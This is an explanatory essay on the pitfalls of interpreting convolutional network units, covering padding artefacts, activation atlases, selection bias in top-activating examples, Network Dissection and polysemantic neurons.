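In one scene, a traffic light was clearly visible inside the affected band, but the detector gave it a score of 7%. Shifting the picture up or down to move the light out of the band made the score high again. Filling the border with mirrored values instead of zeros let the detector find lights in the former blind spot.

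The stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, can make the problem lopsided. Padding adds a zero at each end of a row, so 224 pixels become 226 numbers. A three-wide window that moves two pixels at a time last covers numbers 223 to 225, so it uses the zero on the left but not the one on the right. With 225 pixels, it uses both. ImageNet networks usually take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, and in several of them Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filter near such layers was visibly asymmetric. Retraining with 225 × 225 pixels, without adding any image information, strongly reduced the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of five networks by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Some of the structure in the original filters was evidently an adaptation to the padding rather than to the photographs.

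Ordinary photographs hide these artefacts under normal activity, so Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues recommend uninformative inputs in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*. A uniformly grey, white or black image should produce flat feature maps, so any line or checkerboard in them comes from the network's own arithmetic. Random noise also works, especially when one averages the maps over several noise images. A third option is to place one simple object on a plain background. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, one such object produced nine separate areas of activity in a single layer. The layer's filters had gaps between their weights, and the distance between the nine areas equalled the size of the gaps. In a busy street scene, a viewer could easily have mistaken these areas for nine objects.

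Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, estimated how many filters are sensitive to the border. They ran a batch of photographs through three pretrained networks and compared each filter's activations along each edge of the grid with its activations in the middle. Ordinary edge detectors also respond to padding, so a filter counted only if its border values stood out even against the most extreme values in the middle. About 2% of the filters qualified, including 81 in ResNet-50 and 138 in MobileNetV3. A slightly looser threshold raised the ResNet-50 count to 193. In the examples they show, the special response at the border disappeared when they replaced the zero padding with mirrored pixels.

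One example from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues was active along the second row from the top, where its window doesn't touch the padding, so it must have received the information about the border from an earlier layer. Ignoring the outermost ring of a feature map therefore isn't always enough. Border activity also isn't necessarily a defect. The researchers think the network may use it, since knowing how far a pattern is from the edge can help with photographs that people have framed in predictable ways.

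Chollet's cats-and-dogs network has no padding, so its grids shrink from 180 to 178 pixels in the first layer, and padding can't have affected his cat figure. The structural-mechanics network does use padding, and a bright frame in one of its feature maps could come from that padding.

### From one image to a million

Carter and colleagues describe the dependence on a single input as a major weakness of visualising activations, and compare it to inspecting one tree at a time when one wants a map of the forest. Their solution, the activation atlas, starts with a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set. For each photograph, they pick a random position in a chosen layer, avoiding the edges because of boundary effects, and record every channel's activation there. That gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. An algorithm then arranges the lists on a plane so that similar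 ones are close together. Carter and colleagues draw a grid over the plane, average the lists in each cell and synthesise an image for each cell that would produce roughly that average.

The resulting atlas looks like a map, with regions for animal heads, fur, water, text, people and fruit. It shows which combinations of activations are common, but not what a particular channel responds to. Unlike a feature map, it also does not show where in a picture a channel was active. The atlas averages the activations in each cell, and the choice of cell size is somewhat arbitrary, like the width of the bars in a histogram. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong size can hide important features.

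An activation atlas still depends on its input, because it can only contain activations that occur in the sampled photographs. In the region with people, the synthesised images have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training data. They found that 100,000 activations were often enough, so the source of the pictures matters more than their number. For example, a million drawings in which every hinge is red and nothing else is would not distinguish a hinge detector from a red detector.

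The atlas is perhaps most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on new pictures. In a version that compares "grey whale" with "great white shark", Carter and colleagues noticed an image that resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to great white shark. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two of five images, and in about half when the researchers picked the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just covering the original object. These tests provide far stronger evidence than the atlas alone, though they come from one network, and not every pair of classes yielded such a patch.

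*ChannelExplorer*, by contrast, keeps the individual channels but discards the positions of their activations. Its table has a row for each channel and a column for each image. To fill each cell, the tool reduces a whole feature map to one number, by default the sum of all activations above an automatically chosen threshold. A channel that responds to tiger sharks but not to the other classes has a dark stripe in its row under the tiger shark images. Finding the same pattern in feature maps would mean comparing dozens of pictures by eye.

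In the same table, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues show one channel in InceptionV3 that lights up in the bottom left corner and another that lights up along the border, whatever the input image. A reader who saw the feature map for only one image could mistake either pattern for a response to the background.

The meaning of a stripe still depends on which classes the user has loaded. In one of their examples, these are two kinds of shark, two kinds of cat and one kind of dog. If a channel is active for both sharks and nothing else, it may be responding to water. A stripe for tiger sharks alone is harder to explain that way, because the pictures of great white sharks presumably contain water as well. To test for water, the user would have to add boats or seals. The views also become too crowded to read beyond about 100 images per class. And because the tool discards positions, the user has to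 open the feature map to see whether a channel was active on the shark or next to it.

The background can change the activations considerably, even within one class. When Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded 20 images per class, the activations for the bison images formed two clusters, one for bison in cold surroundings and one for bison in hot surroundings. The oxen also split in two, into musk oxen and bulls. Someone who inspected the feature maps for only one bison image would have seen activations typical of one climate, but nothing in the maps would have indicated this.

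## Choosing which images, channels and runs to show

A feature map for one randomly drawn photograph gives little information about a channel, but that information is unbiased, and each further random photograph improves the estimate of what the channel does. Photographs chosen because the channel responds well to them give biased information, and adding more chosen by the same rule doesn't remove the bias. The same problem arises when people choose which channels of a layer to show, or which run to show of an algorithm that produces a different image each time.

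Sometimes an author cherry-picks, showing the cases that support a claim without mentioning the others. An author may also pick a clear example and say so. Top-activating images are selective even if nobody wants to prove anything, because the method picks only the images with the highest activations.

A reader usually can't tell cherry-picking from honest illustration from the figure alone, since both produce a clear example, so the caption has to include how the example was chosen. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare synthesised images from seven methods for the same few labels. They explain in the caption that they didn't cherry-pick the labels but used those for which earlier papers had published images. This is useful to know, but any cherry-picking in the earlier papers would carry over.

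### How many channels look meaningful by chance

Suppose one channel in a hundred has a feature map that looks meaningful by accident, perhaps because its activity happens to fall on the cat's eyes. A layer of 512 channels then contains about five such maps on average. If the accidents are independent, someone who looks through the whole layer has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^512). With only 69 channels, the chance is still just over 50%.

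Real channels aren't independent, because many respond to the same edges and colours. The average is still five maps per layer that look meaningful by accident, but one layer may have none and another a dozen. Other free choices matter more. An author who can also choose among ten photographs and four such layers has 20,480 maps to pick from, about 205 of which look meaningful by accident.

A figure can thus show one convincing channel even if no channel in the layer has a clear meaning. The same figure is much better evidence if the author picked the channel before looking at its map, because a channel picked that way has only a 1% chance of looking convincing by accident.

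Ranking units by a score and showing the best ones doesn't solve the problem if the score is noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied this in two language models, using features from sparse autoencoders. These are small added networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. One language model described each feature from examples, and another scored the description. When the researchers drew new examples from the same collection of texts, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less, on three of the four scores tested. Average scores were fairly stable, so the method might still describe a whole population of features, but a list of the ten most interpretable features mostly contained ones that had scored well by chance.

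### What the top nine leave out

ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million photographs, so the nine that activate a unit most are about 0.0007% of the data, and they are the least typical images for that unit.

A hypothetical unit responds to both dog faces and flowers in a dataset with 10,000 photographs of each. Its activations average 10 for dog faces and 8 for flowers, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A random flower activates the unit more than a random dog face about one time in four, so the full data would not justify calling it a dog detector. But the ninth-highest dog activation will be around 16.2, and on average only 0.2 flowers get that high. The nine images that activate the unit most will therefore all show dogs about four times out of five.

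This bias grows with the dataset, unlike the uncertainty from looking at a single photograph, which shrinks. With a million photographs of each kind, the ninth-highest dog activation is around 18.6, and the expected number of flower photographs above it falls to 0.06. The DeepVis channel that looked like a dog-face detector until it responded to flowers on a blanket may be a real example.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that the top nine images for a multifaceted unit, which responds strongly to several distinct kinds of image, may show only one of those kinds. They add that the dataset may not contain the images that would reveal most about a unit.

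Every unit has nine top-activating images, even if it has no clear preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on describing neurons in image classifiers, notes that some of a neuron's top-ranked images have activations that are low relative to its median. Its method therefore filters images by the ratio of their activation to the median as well as by rank. A figure that shows nine photographs without their activation values gives readers no way to tell whether those values are 50 times the median or only twice.

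Some researchers instead set an activation threshold and show images that exceed it. Very strong activations are rarer than fairly strong ones, so many of these images barely exceed the threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this boundary bias and argue that a slight change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and make the feature appear to mean something else. They measured the effect on a simple simulated distribution, so their results don't show how large it is for photographs.

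### A neuron with three meanings

The best-known demonstration of how top examples mislead uses text rather than images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one per neuron in its last layer. They looked for the sentences that activated neuron 221 most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a neat explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on which collection they used.

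To find out how common this was, the researchers drew sets of ten sentences from four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

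| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones, so the annotators were finding real patterns. But each neuron showed an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a shared theme among the top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

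If people found patterns in random sets of photographs as often as they did in random sentences, 14% of the time, a layer of 512 channels would yield about seventy meaningful-looking sets by chance, rather than five. The rate for photographs may be different.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the apparent meaning changed. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. The sentences with the highest activations in each collection therefore come from different regions of BERT's internal space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common topic, whether or not that topic increases along the direction. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found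 56 patterns per hundred sets of sentences and another found 160 (a set could have more than one).

In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others also made up 48% of the top examples, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion remained even without these outliers.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words or word pieces occurred in each band. For 0.8% of the neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent as activation rose in all four collections, and for another 0.8% it became steadily less frequent. Almost no such pairs would be expected by chance. The researchers found these patterns by using the whole range of activations, and they argue that the patterns would be hard to see in the top ten sentences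 alone.

### The same test with images

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for similar illusions in images. The tool presented in *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) can be used for this, since it shows a neuron's top-activating images from several datasets side by side. In one experiment, the researchers gave each handwritten digit its own colour and trained a small network on the coloured digits. Neurons 2 and 34 both appeared to respond to pink fives. When the researchers swapped the colours between digits, neuron 2 still responded to fives, while neuron 34 responded to other digits that were now pink. The original top images couldn't have revealed this difference, because every five was pink.

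Response strength wouldn't have separated the two neurons correctly either. On the recoloured digits, neuron 34's highest activation was 83.5% of its original maximum, compared with 71.3% for neuron 2. A reader who took the higher figure as a sign that a neuron had kept its meaning would have picked the wrong neuron if the supposed meaning was "five".

Sarkar and colleagues took three random neurons from a network trained on ImageNet and compared their top photographs with their top images from a set of sketches. One neuron seemed to respond to animals in water, one to ancient buildings and one to hourglasses and similar objects, and all three kept roughly these meanings in the sketches. Another neuron, number 177, responded most to the same categories in a new set of natural photographs, but mostly to different ones in the sketches. So the illusion also occurs in image models, but not in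 every neuron. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues didn't have blind annotators judge a large sample of neurons, so their examples don't show how often an image neuron's apparent meaning changes.

### Pictures tuned until they make sense

Selection can also happen before anyone picks a unit, while researchers are developing the method that draws the pictures. An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, makes this argument about images synthesised by optimisation. Its steps are roughly these:

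1. What a picture of a unit looks like depends on many settings, such as the penalties that the algorithm puts on certain patterns.
2. Researchers try out settings and keep the ones that make the pictures more intelligible to people.
3. A procedure developed in this way is biased towards intelligible pictures.
4. A result can confirm a hypothesis only if the researchers fixed the procedure before seeing how the result came out.
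5. Intelligible pictures from such a procedure therefore don't confirm that the network's units are intelligible.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Simple optimisation often produces fine, high-frequency patterns that activate a unit strongly but look like noise to people. Researchers have added a series of constraints to suppress these patterns, and the article *Feature Visualization* says that useful pictures require a more natural structure. Suppressing the patterns does no harm if natural images don't contain them, but the essay points out that nobody has conclusively shown this.

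The fourth step is an analogy with psychology, where researchers who analyse the same data in many ways will eventually find a statistically significant effect. In the analogy, the network's properties are the data, the drawing procedure is the statistical analysis, and a researcher's sense that a picture is intelligible is the significance threshold. Psychologists deal with the problem by specifying the analysis in advance, but according to the essay, feature-visualisation research has no such custom.

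A bias towards intelligible pictures doesn't make every picture intelligible, so the argument shows less than it may seem to. A few settings shared by a thousand units can't contain a separate picture for each one. If researchers tuned the settings on ten units, then kept those settings fixed and got distinct and intelligible pictures for most of the other 990, the pictures would be evidence about those units. This would also satisfy the fourth step, because the researchers would have fixed the procedure before seeing the new pictures.

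Activation pictures involve fewer settings, but the argument applies to them too. Someone chooses the photograph, the layer, the palette and the rescaling rule, and may choose them to make the picture look good, as Chollet did with the rescaling rule.

According to the essay, exploration is legitimate as long as researchers label it as exploration. Researchers can't plan a test for a hypothesis they haven't thought of yet, and looking at pictures is a good way to find one. Carter and colleagues, for example, got the idea for their baseball patch from an odd-looking picture in an activation atlas and then tested it. Presenting the picture itself as proof would have been a mistake.

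### Choosing the clearest face

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, recommend a way of choosing images that at first seems to conflict with this argument. The TRIBE v2 model predicts how strongly each part of the human cortex will respond when a person watches a video in a brain scanner. Bladon and Bent synthesised still images to produce strong predicted responses in seven brain regions, with five runs per region from different random starts. If the model has learned how the brain is organised, the images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, should look like faces.

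They report facial features in all five runs for this region, but the run with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. They conclude that activation is a weak guide to how recognisable an image is, and advise researchers to choose representative images by inspecting several runs. Their main figure shows 35 images, five for each region, with the activation printed below each. However, one of the face images is a replacement, described in the caption as the clearest face the procedure has produced.

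The advice makes sense for choosing an illustration. The image with the highest activation is an extreme and may not be typical of the runs. The optimised image activated the predicted face region about four times as strongly as the only photograph of a face tested. With colour allowed, the optimiser added fine texture on top of the face.

The advice doesn't work for testing the model. An image chosen because it looks like a face can't help to show whether the images look like faces. Its value as evidence would also depend on how many runs it was chosen from. If one run in twenty produced a clear face by luck, the chance of getting at least one would be 23% with five runs and 92% with fifty.

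The claim about faces could still hold without the replaced image, because the other four remain. But Bladon and Bent judged those images knowing which region they belonged to, and the comparisons of settings in their appendix all concern the face region. The other six regions used the same settings, so they are closer to a real test. Even for these regions, it isn't always clear what would have counted as failure. The images for a motion-sensitive region contain streaks that Bladon and Bent interpret as frozen motion, but they also say that one might have expected no result, since the images were still.

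A stricter test would be easy to run. One could shuffle the 35 original images, remove the labels, and ask people who haven't seen the paper to match each image to one of seven descriptions, such as "faces" or "places". People who guessed at random would get about one in seven right. The researchers could still put the clearest face on the first page, as long as they scored all 35 images.

### Showing more than the best cases

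The simplest safeguard is to pick units at random, as Zeiler and Fergus did for their display of top-activating patches. Researchers studying special units can compare them with random ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for "Rosetta neurons", which are matched between an image generator and another vision model. An AI judge uses each neuron's top 20 images to classify the neuron as responding to one visual feature or several. The same judge classifies 100 random neurons from each model, so any bias towards finding a common theme would show up in both groups.

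Publishing every channel removes the author's choice altogether, but the reader then makes one instead. In the textbook's sheet of 1,472 channels, a 1% accident rate would produce about 15 meaningful-looking tiles, and those are the ones that people notice. The sheet also still depends on one photograph. Each of these practices controls one choice and leaves others open:

| Work | Choice of units | Choice of images |
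|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Random | Nine strongest patches per channel |
| Deep Learning with Python, whole-layer figure | All | One photograph |
| Sarkar and colleagues, three ImageNet neurons | Random | Strongest images from each of two datasets |
| Bladon and Bent | Seven brain regions | All five runs, with one face replaced |

Researchers can add examples from the rest of the activation range to correct the bias of top-activating images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues measured how much this helps in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), using 1,000 features from sparse autoencoders trained on vision models. They drew the features at random after excluding some kinds, such as features that were never active or responded mostly to backgrounds. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model with vision, saw examples for a feature and then had to choose which of two new images activated it more,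 so guessing would be right half the time. The two images were similar overall but had very different activations.

For features from the vision model DINOv3, the accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Top examples only | Top and low-activating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.9% |

The gain was largest where the images resemble each other most. If the top images all show small brown birds with striped wings, similar birds without stripes that barely activate the feature suggest that the stripes matter. Having more images to look at is unlikely to explain the gain alone. When Gu and colleagues instead added reconstructions of images with the feature turned up or down, accuracy on NABirds rose only to 68.2%, and on ImageNet it fell to 71.4%. The study doesn't show that people would benefit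 equally, since a language model made all the judgements.

The low end of the activation range differs between units. After a ReLU, a large share of the dataset may be tied at zero. Many neurons in the visual cortex, however, fire all the time and can drop below their usual rate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey neurons, therefore runs 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a model of each neuron and collects both the most and the least activating ones. According to the study, the top images alone would capture only half of the axis along which such neurons respond.

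Sampling the whole activation range has drawbacks too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that descriptions based only on top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but missed the rest of the distribution. When they drew examples evenly from ten activation levels, some descriptions became too broad to be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches for text features, using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. It also tests the descriptions on different articles from those used to write them, so a description can't score well just by fitting the examples it was based on.

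Testing a description only on the images that activate a unit most can miss that the description is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs and someone calls it an animal detector, all nine top images fit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that such a test ignores images that fit the description but don't activate the unit. They recommend measuring how well the unit's activations correlate with the presence of the described thing across the whole dataset. Cats and horses with low activations would then count against "animal".

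Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Random samples are cheaper but often contain no example of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues instead oversample images that strongly activate the neuron and that an image model, which is cheap to run, rates as fitting the description. They then weight each image to correct for how likely it was to be picked. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. The sample is as selective as a row of top-activating images, but the researchers can remove the bias from their estimate because they know the probability of selecting each image.

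## When a single filter can be said to detect something

Someone who calls a unit a dog detector may mean that it responds to most dogs, that it responds to little else, or that on average it responds more to dogs than to other things. A unit can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

Suppose a unit is active for 90% of dog photographs and 5% of other photographs, in a collection where 1% of the photographs show dogs. Among 10,000 photographs, it is active for 90 of the 100 that show dogs and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Although it is active for most dog photographs, only 90 of the 585 photographs that activate it, or about 15%, show dogs.

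The share of dogs that activate the unit is its hit rate, also known as recall. The share of activating photographs that show dogs is its precision. For the average response, a common measure of selectivity compares two means:

```
selectivity = (mean for dogs − mean for others) / (mean for dogs + mean for others)
```

If the unit outputs 10 when it is active and 0 otherwise, its means are 9 and 0.5, and its selectivity is 0.89 out of a possible 1. The table compares it with two other imaginary units on the same photographs.

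| Unit | Hit rate | Precision | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 10 for 90 dogs and 495 others, otherwise 0 | 90% | 15% | 0.89 |
| Outputs 10 for 5 dogs, otherwise 0 | 5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Outputs 11 for every dog and 10 for everything else | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

The second unit has perfect selectivity but misses 95 dogs. The third has almost no selectivity, but a threshold of 10.5 separates dogs from everything else without error.

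Precision also depends on how common dogs are in the collection. The first unit, unchanged, would have a precision of 95% if half the photographs showed dogs, but under 2% if one in a thousand did. Real units output a range of numbers, so precision and hit rate also depend on the chosen threshold. Raising it usually improves precision and lowers the hit rate.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of channels. Their method needs pictures in which people have already marked what is where, so they merged several such collections into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each channel, the method works as follows:

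1. Run all the pictures through the network and collect the channel's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled picture, filling the gaps by interpolation, and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. The marked area is the mask, *M*.
4. For each concept, measure how well the mask overlaps with the area that people labelled, *L*.
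5. Give the channel the name of the best-matching concept, provided the overlap score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

```
IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|
```

The top of the fraction counts the pixels in both areas, and the bottom counts those in at least one. Both counts include all pictures with labels of the relevant type. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that its channels match, so ten channels that match "dog" add only one to the total. Because every channel has its own threshold, multiplying a channel's activations by a constant doesn't affect its score.

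The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If we count hit rate and precision in pixels, the score works out as

```
IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/hit rate − 1)
```

A channel with a precision and a hit rate of 8% each therefore passes, even though 92% of the area it marks lies outside the concept and it misses 92% of the concept's area. This is still far better than chance, since a random mask would score about 0.003 for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels. The best bus and aeroplane channels do much better than the cut-off requires. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer paper on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report scores above 0.25 for these channels, which would mean a precision and a hit rate of over 40% each if the two were equal.

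A low score can also result from the mask's small size. The mask covers about 0.5% of the total area, so for a concept that covers 10% of it, such as sky perhaps, even a mask that fell entirely within the concept would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not which networks have more. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but a weak basis for calling any particular channel a detector.

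Bau and colleagues also had people check the names. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters found 194 of the 256 channels interpretable. By the raters' own descriptions, 114 of these responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to parts, 12 to colours and 8 to materials. The raters accepted the automatic name for 71% of the interpretable channels, compared with 91% for names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. But raters saw only the fifteen images with the most strongly activated patches, so they judged only whether a name fitted a channel's strongest responses. For one channel, a person wrote "windows" and the software chose "chequered". Both names may fit the top patches, even though only the second would fit a chessboard.

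### The Monarch butterfly unit

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several definitions of a detector to the same units. The study recorded 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet while the network processed 721,536 photographs that it had labelled correctly. Two of these layers are fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and outputs one number per photograph instead of a grid.

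One of their measures approximates the criterion behind an earlier claim. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had reported that networks trained only to classify scenes develop units for objects such as lamps. They counted a unit as a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues used the photographs' class labels in place of human raters. They also computed the selectivity score above, as well as three measures from signal detection:

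- the hit rate at perfect precision, with the threshold just above the strongest activation from any other class
- the hit rate at 95% precision
- maximum informedness, which is the hit rate plus the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold, minus 1, at whichever threshold makes this highest.

For the imaginary unit that responds to 90% of dogs and 5% of other photographs, informedness is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85.

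Different criteria give very different answers for unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer. Of its 60 most activating photographs, 59 show Monarch butterflies, and its selectivity is 0.92. By the 2014 criterion, it is a Monarch detector. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 photographs misses 95% of them. At the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, the unit detects most of the Monarchs, but only about 1% of the photographs above the threshold show one. (Gale and colleagues report over 99% false alarms, but their other figures for the unit imply at most 98.7%. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) The unit doesn't respond at all to 72 of the Monarchs.

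The highest hit rate at perfect precision for any unit was 8%, from another unit that preferred Monarchs. None of the units was what some psychologists call a grandmother cell, one that responds more strongly to every member of a class than to anything outside it. Bowers, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier found such units in small networks trained to remember lists of words.

The selectivity score was especially misleading. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9. The unit with the highest score, 0.94, had only 11 photographs from its preferred class among its top 100. Another unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top photographs was the orangutan, at 14%. Many units in these layers output zero for most photographs, so a class can get a high score because a few of its members activate the unit.

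Gale and colleagues also tested 49 channels, in three networks, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. All 49 channels were more active for buses on average. But for the best channel, only 58 of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed a bus, and for nine channels none did. One of these nine had the highest overlap score in its network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Network Dissection measures where in a street scene a channel is active, whereas ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. A photograph labelled as a car may have a bus in the background. But this seems unlikely to explain all nine channels.

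They conclude that networks trained to classify images don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that precision among the top images, the selectivity score and Network Dissection have all led researchers to claim detectors that aren't there. They accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition. One definition they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that its hit rate and precision are both above 50%. This seems a sensible minimum for ordinary use of the word.

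The test is demanding for a rare class, however, and Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that found 94% of them would have to stay below the threshold for 99.8% of all other photographs for even half of its detections to be Monarchs. The test can also identify only detectors of things that have a label. Unit 1199 might detect orange and black patterns very reliably, but ImageNet has no such class. Gale and colleagues similarly say that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the name "Monarch detector" and much weaker evidence against the idea that the unit detects anything. Whether the network needs the unit to recognise butterflies is a separate question, which researchers study by ablation.

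### Single units and random mixtures

Perhaps the mistake comes earlier, in looking for detectors one unit at a time. Directions, the weighted mixtures of units from the BERT experiment, may carry meaning too. One example is 0.6 times the first channel minus 0.8 times the second. A single channel is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for all the others.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network hadn't trained on and found those that most activated a single unit, then those that most activated a random direction, which is a random mixture of units. With handwritten digits, a random direction might favour digits with a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet and ImageNet photographs, the images for random directions also seemed to belong together. The researchers concluded that single units are no better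 than random directions for finding meaning, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. They judged this by eye from a few rows of top images and didn't count how often the images shared a feature.

Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information, then used Network Dissection to count the distinct concepts the mixtures matched. The number was 80% lower than for the original channels. When they mixed the channels only partly, in small steps, the number fell gradually. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

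A network can work just as well with mixed channels, since the next layer can undo the mixing. The longer paper confirmed this by retraining the later layers of an AlexNet, which reached 51.9% accuracy with the original channels and 51.7% with the mixed ones. A network's classification accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many of its units have a recognisable meaning.

The ReLU gives some reason to expect channels to be special. It acts on each channel separately, so training can make use of the point where each channel crosses zero, and a random mixture of channels has no such point. But Network Dissection can only count concepts in its own vocabulary, so the 80% drop doesn't show that the mixtures were meaningless.

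The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show a random mixture whose top images look consistently like heads, although its overlap score over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single channel. Random directions also did as well as single neurons when Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators judged top sentences. *Feature Visualization* reports that, in its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. The random directions shown in the article can't indicate how much less often, because the authors hand-picked them for being interpretable.

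### Cats, foxes and cars

Single units may be better than random directions and still not be the right units of meaning. The standard example is unit 55 in mixed4e, a middle layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). *Feature Visualization* reports that this unit responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The paper found this by synthesising several images at once while rewarding the optimiser for making them different.

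A unit like this is polysemantic. Suppose it responded to every cat, fox and car in a collection where all three were equally common, and to nothing else. It would have a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 33% as a cat detector, but it would detect "cats, foxes or cars" perfectly. However, that category is of no use for understanding the network, except as a description of this unit.

A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Another unit in the same article responds to several kinds of ball, which look quite different but share an obvious name. A third seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied images suggested that it responds to dog fur more generally. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Whether a unit responds to one thing or to several depends partly on which things people consider related. The article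 doesn't suggest any feature shared by the cats, foxes and cars that activate unit 55, though a reader might look for one, such as two bright round shapes side by side.

One proposed cause is superposition, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes as a network encoding more features than it has orthogonal directions (directions at right angles to one another). A layer with 256 channels has at most 256 of these. The idea assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists several kinds of evidence for this view, including word representations in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

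A toy layer with four units can illustrate how this might work. If each unit has a meaning of its own, the layer can represent four things. If each thing instead activates a pair of units, there are six possible pairs:

| Thing | Active units |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Fox | 1 and 3 |
| Car | 1 and 4 |
| Tree | 2 and 3 |
| Boat | 2 and 4 |
| Cup | 3 and 4 |

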